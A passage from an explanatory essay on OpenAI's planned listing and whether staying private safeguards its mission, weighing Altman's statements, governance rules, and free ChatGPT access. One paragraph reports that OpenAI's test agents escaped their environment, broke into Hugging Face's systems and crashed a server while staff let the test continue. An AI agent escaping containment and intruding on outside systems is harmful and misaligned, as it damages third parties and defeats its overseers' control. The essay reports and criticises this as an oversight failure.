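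Altman has mixed feelings about a listing. In December 2025 he said, "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%" (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*). But he liked the idea that the public could share in the growth of AI companies, and he said OpenAI needed a lot of capital. He also expected OpenAI to exceed the legal limits on how many shareholders a private company can have. A US company that exceeds those limits generally has to publish regular accounts even if it never holds an IPO.

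### The case for staying private

When OpenAI announced its draft prospectus in June, it said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but did not name them. Altman was a little more specific in September, saying in a remark Yildirim quotes that OpenAI's mission would require some choices that were "not obviously in the interest of our business". Delaying a profitable model for safety reasons would be one example.

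OpenAI's charter already bars directors from considering profits when they make that decision. If Altman still thought a listing would make such decisions harder, he presumably did not expect this rule to be enough. That would weaken the argument that the Foundation's control makes the listing harmless.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, an ordinary listed company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have special structures meant to protect a public mission. She concludes that all three favour their financial interests when conflicts arise, because AI costs so much that they have to satisfy investors. If she is right, critics have less reason to worry about the IPO itself, because private investors already have much of the influence they fear.

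OpenAI's record as a private company gives some support to this view. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain says staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

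This was a serious failure of oversight, and California's attorney general is investigating it. No published evidence shows that OpenAI continued the tests for revenue, so the cause may have been poor judgement rather than commercial pressure. But being private did not guarantee that OpenAI would be cautious, and *OpenAI Report Card* also counts four safety teams that it dissolved over about two years, all before it had public shareholders who could have asked for this.

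Other decisions point the other way. OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability. After a fairly short pause, it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra a week later. In November, while already preparing for a 2027 listing, it began letting four outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

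Critics have less evidence that a listing would reduce free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI still offered a free version in December 2026, and growing advertising revenue gave it a commercial reason to continue. But the new measure could make OpenAI less willing to wait for free users to start paying. Suppose one free user in twenty will spend $240 on a subscription three years from now. Each free user is then worth an average of about $9 today at a discount rate of 10%, but only about $3.60 at 50%. If OpenAI used the higher rate, it would have less reason to pay for free users' computing.

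Anthropic's experience as a listed company may soon provide better evidence than any of these arguments. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, with a separate trust meant to protect its mission, and it needs about as much computing. But it had been listed for only about two weeks when Brockman wrote his memo.
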